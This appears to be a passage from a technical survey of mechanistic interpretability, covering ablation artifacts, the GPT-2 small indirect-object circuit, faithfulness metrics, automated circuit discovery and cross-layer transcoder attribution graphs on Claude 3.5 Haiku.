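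Suppose two neurons always have the same output, which is 2 for half of all pictures and 10 for the rest. Zero ablation sets the first neuron to 0 and mean ablation sets it to 6, neither of which it ever outputs normally. Resample ablation sets it to 2 or 10, but half the time that value differs from the second neuron's. In all three cases, later layers can receive a combination of values that never occurs in ordinary use and that they were not trained to handle.

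This problem is hard to avoid. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping single neurons' values will eventually produce activity outside the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the neurons. In their example, the normal activity of two neurons fills a disc of radius r. Combining the first neuron's value from the point (r, 0) with the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre.

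An ablation can therefore do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion takes away information that the network needs. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or as something it has never met. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that does the least harm:

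a* = argmin_a E[ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ]

Here M(X) is the normal output, M(X, a) is the output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference. They tested this on GPT-2 small, in a task that involves choosing the right name to finish a sentence. For the median component, replacing it with the best constant did only 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using its mean, and 18% as much as using a resampled value. Most of the damage measured by the usual ablations therefore came from the replacement value, not from the loss of the component.

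Zero can even reverse a component's message. Imagine a neuron that outputs 4 for a true statement and 0 for the matching false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement signals "false", while setting it to 2 removes the distinction. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express this as a scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the present one. Normal operation has λ = 1, removing the distinction gives 0 and a full reversal gives −1. With m = 2 and Δ = −4, zero ablation has λ = −1. For other neurons, the same procedure would land somewhere else on the scale, so two zero ablations may not be comparable.

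Shah and colleagues acknowledge that ablation does not truly remove a component. COAR predicts how the output responds to a particular disturbance. When they halved the activity of ResNet-18's filters instead of setting the filters' weights to zero, COAR's scores were similar, and the scores from halving also predicted the effects of zeroing. This is somewhat reassuring, although both methods push activity in the same direction. The unnatural activity matters less when ablation is used to edit a network, because the edited network keeps running in that state.

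### Right answers through unnatural routes

Unnatural activity is a greater problem for explanations. Some of it is harmless because it has no effect on later layers, but Grant and colleagues show that it can also activate pathways that ordinary inputs never activate. An intervention can then give the expected result through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could notice this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and ran about 1.4 million interventions. One obvious check is to measure how far the altered activity is from the nearest normal activity. On a task about pronouns, this check was worse than chance at picking out the successes that relied on a planted pathway.

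A better test reran the intervention while keeping every later neuron within its normal range, and measured how much of the result remained. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 (0.5 is chance) when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons being out of range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one grammar test. For that test, Liu and Chen had blocked the genuine route and trained the intervention to find another. These experiments replaced activity in language models, so the rates may differ for zeroed filters in an image classifier.

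### Interactions in language models

Researchers have since applied COAR's method to other units, such as the steps in a language model's written reasoning. In 2026, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* introduced AttriCoT, which alters these steps, records how the probabilities of later steps change, and fits a linear regression.

Scores that take less computation than interventions can be a poor substitute for them. *reward-lens* (2026) examined 64 components of language models that rate answers, comparing each component's direct contribution to the final rating with the effect of patching it. Across the reported tests, the rank correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.28 to 0.13. Late components made the largest direct contributions, but patching early ones had the largest effects.

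Even measured effects depend on the state of the other components. In the three-component example, removing component 1 from the intact network causes a loss of 4, but adding it to an empty network produces a gain of only 1. The difference of 3 is the interaction with component 3. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding comparison for attention heads. One method puts a head's activity from an altered input into a normal run, and the other puts its normal activity into a run on the altered input. When the two inputs differed by a single word, the two methods ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. In GPT-2 XL, on a task about ordering years, the correlation was 0.10.

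The interaction provably disappears if later layers respond linearly to the changes. It was also practically zero in 99 of 129 small artificial networks that researchers use to test explanation methods. A method's success on those networks may therefore be weak evidence that it works on networks produced by training.

Strong interactions can hide components that take over when others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores every attention head in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, to find heads whose effect has grown. On one benchmark, this raised the accuracy of finding backup heads from 0.665 to 0.941, where 0.5 is chance.

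Ahmad and colleagues argue that some apparent backups were active all along. In four language models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal in those neurons gradually and measured the contribution of other components, which they had chosen because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth. For 68 of the 81 components that the signal could reach, the contribution E changed roughly in a straight line:

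E(λ) = own + γ·λ

γ was negative for 52 of the 68 components. Many of these normally opposed the verdict, and their opposition weakened along with the signal, which looked like compensation. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. The term γ·λ makes one component's effect depend on another's activity, as 3·m1·m3 does in the example, but with a negative sign in these 52 cases. A linear model of ablations can only average over this dependence.

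## How GPT-2 small picks the right name in a sentence

COAR only scores a network's components. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to identify which components of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, produce one narrow skill, and what each of them does. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Many researchers have since re-examined the explanation with different tests and models.

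GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Every word has its own list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. An attention head copies information from one word's stream to another's. At position i it adds

h_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} A_ij · W · x_j

where x_j is the stream at position j, W is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies, and A_ij is the share of attention that the head gives to position j. The shares add up to 1. To set them, the head computes a query at position i and a key at each position j, and attends most where the two match. The information it copies is called the value.

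After the last layer, the model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference D, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, D averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" e^3.56 ≈ 35 times as likely as "John".

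### Patching one path at a time

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues patched in activity from altered sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These sentences keep the grammar but repeat no name, so nothing marks one name as the right answer. If patching a head lowers D, the head carried information the model needed.

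Patching a head also changes the inputs of later heads, and ordinary patching measures all these effects together. Path patching isolates the route from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the model's final output, or the query, key or value of a later head.

1. Run the original and altered sentences and record every head's output.
2. Run the original again, but give the sender its output from the altered sentence and freeze every other head at its original output. Record the input that would now reach the receiver.
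3. Run the original one last time. Give the receiver the recorded input and let everything after it respond normally.
4. Measure the change in D, and average it over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Suppose head A adds 3 to D, and a later head B subtracts 0.6 times whatever A added. Then D = 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. If ordinary patching reduces A's contribution to zero, B's contribution becomes zero too, and D drops by 1.2, which is A's total effect. Path patching from A to the output keeps B's contribution at −1.8, so D falls from 1.2 to −1.8. This drop of 3 is A's direct effect.

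### Seven groups of heads

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They looked for heads that directly affected D, then for heads that affected those, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups. (The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.)

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
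| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use the previous-token heads' record to find "went", which also locates the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", read the information stored at the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
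| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Separate experiments support each label. The name movers gave the correct name 59% of their attention on average. To check whether they copy names in general, the researchers fed them many different names. In over 95% of cases, the name was among the five words the head's output favoured most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

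The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues patched in versions of these heads' output with one or both signals changed, and found that

D ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. T is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for a reversed one. The model relies more on where the repeated name stood than on which name it was. Reversing both signals took D from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had "Mary".

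If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, as the explanation holds, it should have trouble when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" lowered D to 1.23 and raised the share of wrong preferences from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John did no harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

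The researchers did not explain the MLP layers, which process each word's stream separately between the attention layers. Removing any one MLP layer except the first hurt performance little, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

The groups are named for what their heads do in this task, but the heads may also do other things. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) identifies the three name movers and two negative name movers from their weights alone, and finds that each also implements many other relations between words. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) finds a similar circuit, part of which carries out a more general procedure for copying one item from a list of options.

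### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit in three ways. F(C) is the average D when every head outside circuit C outputs its average over the altered sentences, and M is the full model.

Faithfulness compares F(C) with F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

Minimality requires that every head matter in some situation. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose its contribution. Every head changed D by at least 1% of its original value, some by little more than that.

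Completeness requires that

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, too many to test. Random sets and whole groups gave small gaps, but a search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire preference of 3.56. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test.

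A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it would have been the better explanation by faithfulness alone. The researchers found its weakness only when they removed more heads from both the circuit and the model.

### Heads that compensate for missing ones

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, D fell by only 5%. The negative name movers made up for part of the loss by reducing D less than before, and one of them began to increase it. The backup heads made up for much of the rest.

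*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the negative heads do. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero) attends to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it counteracts a tendency to repeat "love". When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect remained, measured on ordinary web text.

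This mechanism produces self-repair automatically. If the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress, just as head B in the example stops subtracting when A stops contributing. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the name task. The backup heads, which had not been suppressing the answer beforehand, seemed to work differently.

Self-repair is not peculiar to this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after a whole layer of attention heads is ablated, a later layer seems to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads in several model families on ordinary text. They defined

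self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For D in the example, this gives −1.2 − (−3) = 1.8. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

Some of the repair comes from a rescaling step rather than from other heads. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions end up larger than they otherwise would. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to this step. Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5% in their true-or-false task, where they reversed the signal in selected neurons instead of ablating heads.

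Ahmad and colleagues also tested their straight-line law on the name circuit. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed it, all with negative slopes, and the law does not explain the other three. Suppose a head's contribution is 0.5 − 0.5λ, where λ is the strength of the signal from earlier heads. The head contributes nothing when the model runs normally (λ = 1) and 0.5 when the signal is gone (λ = 0). An investigator who tested only those two points would think a backup had switched on, although the head had followed the same rule throughout.

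### The same circuit with different scores

The figure of 87% depends on how one tests the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same and changed details of the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
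| Replace activity with that from one altered sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate the other heads at every word, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more altered sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The last change affects only the arithmetic. Suppose D is 4 for one sentence and 0.5 for another in the full model, and 3 and 1 for the same sentences in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

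Scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit can therefore disagree with the model on many sentences even when the average score is good. Sentences that named John first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", consistently scored higher than those that named Mary first.

Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Replacing activity with its average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Replacing it with zero removes that information, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that an optimal circuit can be defined only relative to a particular ablation method and measure.

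### Automated circuit discovery

Finding the name circuit took a great deal of manual work. ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, automates the search by starting at the output, ablating each connection in turn and keeping those that matter. Because this is slow for large models, edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each connection from a gradient:

score(u → v) = (a′_u − a_u) · ∂D/∂(input of v)

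Here a_u and a′_u are the outputs of component u on the original and altered inputs. The estimate can be wrong if the gradient changes between the two inputs. EAP-IG, a variant based on integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between them. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

Researchers often grade such algorithms on whether they recover a known circuit, but the score also depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues tested three algorithms, including ACDC, on two tiny networks that a compiler had built from a written program. All three seemed to miss part of the circuit, because the reference circuit assumed zero ablation while the algorithms replaced activity with activity from other inputs. When the reference circuit assumed the same ablation method as the algorithms, all three recovered it perfectly.

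Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track covers naming, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four language models. Faithfulness is

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Instead of judging a single circuit, the benchmark calculates f for a range of circuits, each with a larger share k of the model's connections:

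CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task strongly, and CMD measures how far their behaviour is from the model's. If f is 0 until a circuit has 10% of the connections and 1 after that, CPR is 0.9 and CMD is 0.1. If f jumps to 1.5 instead, CPR improves to 1.35, but CMD worsens to 0.55. Leaving out the negative name movers could raise f above 1 in this way.

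The table shows CMD on the name task, where lower is better. The last column shows how well each method recovered a circuit that the researchers had trained into a separate model. In that column, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion weights) | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patch every connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
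| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learn which connections to keep | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Score whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Patching every connection did badly outside GPT-2 small, although it should be the most accurate method because it measures effects instead of estimating them. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples with it because it is slow. It also measures each connection separately, which can mislead when many are removed together.

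Three teams entered eight methods in a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging several methods' scores raised CPR on GPT-2 small's name task from 1.85 with EAP-IG over inputs to 2.43. Another team resampled the data and discarded connections whose scores changed sign. This method's CMD was 0.02 on GPT-2 small, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where EAP-IG over inputs had scored 0.14. The name task in GPT-2 small leaves little room for improvement on CMD and hardly separates the leading methods.

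The best method still differs between the two measures, CPR and CMD. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its method with a rival, MAttr. MAttr had the higher CPR on the benchmark, though mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model. The new method did better on CMD.

All these algorithms locate a circuit, but they don't show what its parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that working this out still largely requires people.

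### How much the circuits vary

An automated method may return a different circuit when its user changes the settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the overlap between such circuits in a Llama model using the Jaccard index. On a number-comparison task, the researchers changed how EAP-IG combined scores across examples and which replacement values it used. The resulting circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit. On the name task, two variants of EAP produced circuits with an overlap of 0.071.

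New samples of the same kind of sentence can also change the result. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes CEAP, a method whose circuits were about as faithful as those of EAP-IG and at least as stable. It also finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so a single circuit for the whole task may blend several.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on sentence patterns other than the ones used to find them. In one model, a circuit found on sentences that named Mary first had a faithfulness of 0.87 on those sentences but only 0.54 on sentences that named John first. The circuit found on John-first sentences scored 0.94 on those and 0.93 on Mary-first sentences. Someone who tested only the second circuit would have concluded that word order made no difference.

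Low overlap between circuits doesn't necessarily mean that their mechanisms differ, so overlap is a poor substitute for testing what the circuits do. On another task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits from EAP-IG and ACDC in Pythia models. The overlap fell from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.28 in the largest, but the EAP-IG circuits found on one set of inputs kept at least 73% of their accuracy on other sets.

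### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Better data and settings may reduce this variation, but even an exhaustive search can leave many explanations standing. Méloux and colleagues carried one out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, on their tiny network, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. At least two algorithms do this:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

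One of their two searches started from circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that made no mistakes. For each one, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs agreed. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. This strategy already uses interventions and still produced many perfect matches, so intervening does not by itself guarantee a unique answer.

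Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the search from circuits, and fewer than 2% did in the search from algorithms. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the densest circuits.

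Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. A language model has to do far more with its weights, so it might allow fewer explanations of each behaviour. But larger size alone was not enough, because the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

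### Searches that would take too long

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 2^144 ≈ 2 × 10^43 possible sets, far too many to search exhaustively. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a better algorithm could avoid such a search. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention, and proved that many circuit-finding problems are intractable even there. These include finding the smallest circuit that reproduces an output and finding the smallest set of components whose ablation or patching changes it. No algorithm can solve every case of these problems in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Many of the problems remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

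These are worst-case results, and particular networks may be easier. Brute force can also find very small circuits. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports that three of the four S-inhibition heads form a smallest sufficient set for the name task in GPT-2 small, at a threshold of 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increased the smallest set found to four heads. None of the model's 10,296 pairs of heads scored above 0.466. Larger models have many more combinations to check, and one with 1,000 heads has 166 million sets of three.

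Finding a working circuit is easier if it doesn't have to be the smallest. Suppose an investigator puts the 144 heads in some order and removes them one by one. The full model does the task and the empty one does not, so at some point removing a single head makes the model fail. The investigator can find such a point in about eight tests by repeatedly halving the range. The heads left just before that removal form a working circuit that needs that head, though many of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a circuit of this kind is tractable. In practice, researchers can find circuits that work and test them, but they usually can't prove that they have found the smallest one.

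### Different explanations for different purposes

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Likewise, an explanation of a network may be good enough if it lets someone predict or control the network's behaviour.

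The competing accounts of the name task partly fit this view. The small circuit without backup heads is enough to describe how the intact model usually finds the name. Predicting what happens after the name movers are removed also requires the backup heads. But Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose in advance and still found 85 circuits that served it, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one. They suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation would have to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any component out.

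## Two language models divided into learned parts

Wang and colleagues explained the name task in terms of attention heads, but attention heads and single neurons often do several unrelated jobs. Some researchers therefore train a second system to find better parts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this approach to divide up a commercial model's activity, and a group led by researchers at the company Goodfire used it to divide up a small model's weights.

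### More concepts than neurons

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers call these directions features, but they are different from the input features of a credit model.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, and that activations can be negative. The concepts could have directions 120° apart:

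A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read off A, a later neuron multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in A's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is 1 if only A is present, and 0 if only B or only C is. If A and B are both present, the result drops to 0.5, so this works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron's activation changes with all three concepts, so studying that neuron alone would reveal no single meaning.

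A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It converts the activations x into a long list of feature activities z_j, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x:

x̂ = Σ z_j · d_j

Training chooses the directions d_j and the rule for computing z_j so as to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |z_j|

The first term penalises mistakes in rebuilding x. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at a time.

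A sparse autoencoder describes what a network represents at one point, but not how an MLP layer computes it. Each feature usually involves very many neurons, and each neuron applies its own threshold. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained a substitute for the whole layer. Their transcoder receives the MLP layer's input and predicts its output. It has many more units than the layer, but only a few are active at a time. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that a transcoder with an added linear path from input to output offers a better trade-off between interpretable features and preserving the model's predictions than a sparse autoencoder does.

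### A replacement for the MLP layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer l is

ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} D_{k→l} · a_k

where a_k lists the activities of the features that read at layer k, and the matrix D_{k→l} determines what they add at layer l. If a model repeats the same step over several layers, one feature can stand for all the repetitions.

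Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on an 18-layer language model. With 10 million features, it predicted the same next word as the original for 50% of prompts. They used only prompts for which the original predicted the correct word with less than 80% confidence, so very predictable words did not inflate the figure.

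That figure doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Its transcoder had 30 million features, about 235 of them active at each word, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The 18-layer model's transcoder had an error of 11.5% with 88 active features.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model. They fix its attention patterns and rescaling factors to those from the original model's run on that prompt. They also add error terms to make up any difference between the features' output and the original MLP output. If an MLP output should be 10 and the features supply 8, the error term supplies the other 2. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The outputs would match however bad the features were, so the match is no evidence that the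 two models work the same way.

The corrected model makes it possible to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the possible next words. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activity of s and w_{s→t} is the weight of all the direct routes from s to t. A feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. Because attention and rescaling are fixed, the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its total input before the threshold.

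Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than error terms, counting removed nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, and cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

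### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first.

The attribution graph contains a two-step route to "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. This group and the Texas features then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains evidence of a shortcut, so the two-step route is only part of the computation.

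The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. They fixed the groups and their labels before intervening. To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity.

| Intervention | Effect on other features | New output |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" falls, "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
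| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" falls, "Texas" hardly changes | – |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | – | Words that are not capitals |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | – | Sacramento |

For the last test, they took the California features from a prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states also changed the answer, but sometimes required a stronger intervention.

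The effects on other features are weaker evidence than they look. When Lindsey and colleagues changed a feature, they held the MLP outputs at their altered values over a range of layers, so the direct effects within that range matched the graph automatically. They also usually tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. They therefore put most weight on the model's output. A general disturbance could easily have stopped the model from saying "Austin", but it would have been unlikely to make it say "Sacramento".

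The researchers found unexpected planning when the model wrote rhyming verse. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the new line. Replacing them with features for "green" changed the last word, but only if done at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

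Interventions do not always have the expected effect. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one route that estimated the size of the sum and another that computed its last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku's answer became 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

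All these examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the computation.

In more systematic tests, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the original and local replacement models, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences then grew from layer to layer, so an explanation that spans many layers is less reliable than one of its steps.

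### What the graphs leave out

The largest gap in the graphs is their treatment of attention. A graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. In a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Path patching explained this kind of step in GPT-2 small by tracing what influenced each attention head's query and key.

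For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that seem to be active on correct answers. Interventions showed that these features matter, but the graph doesn't explain their role.

Error terms cause a different kind of gap. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace the refusal back to its source.

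The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can help explain the model's output. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to know why the declining features are inactive. The researchers found the declining features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

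The features may also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tend to split a general feature into more specialised ones, which is partly why the researchers group features by hand.

### Repetitions, extensions and random baselines

Other groups have since built their own versions of the method. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, reports that these versions reproduced many of the original findings in open models such as Gemma-2-2B. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reduces the computation needed for training. Training a cross-layer transcoder with the library took 17 hours on eight high-end processors, for a Llama model of about a billion weights and with 65,536 features per layer.

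The method also works on other kinds of network. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) applied it to models of protein sequences in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that after transcoders replaced its MLP layers, an image model could still classify pictures without task-specific training. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained 32 single-layer transcoders for an image generator and found that the layers that process text were easier to imitate than those that process the picture.

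Even with these results, a transcoder may not follow the same steps as the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested one on a small network with a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced a circuit of several successive steps with a sum of single steps, a change encouraged by the penalty on active features.

The Dallas example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model activates "Texas" in layer 5 and uses it to promote "Austin" in layer 10. A cross-layer transcoder could have a Dallas feature in layer 5 that writes "Texas" there and "Austin" directly into layer 10. The transcoder would rebuild both layers' outputs with one active feature instead of two, but its graph would have no step from Texas to Austin. The swap to California can detect this error, because the swap would change the real model's answer but not the transcoder's.

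Ameisen and colleagues describe a milder case. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but it omits the Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other in the single-layer version.

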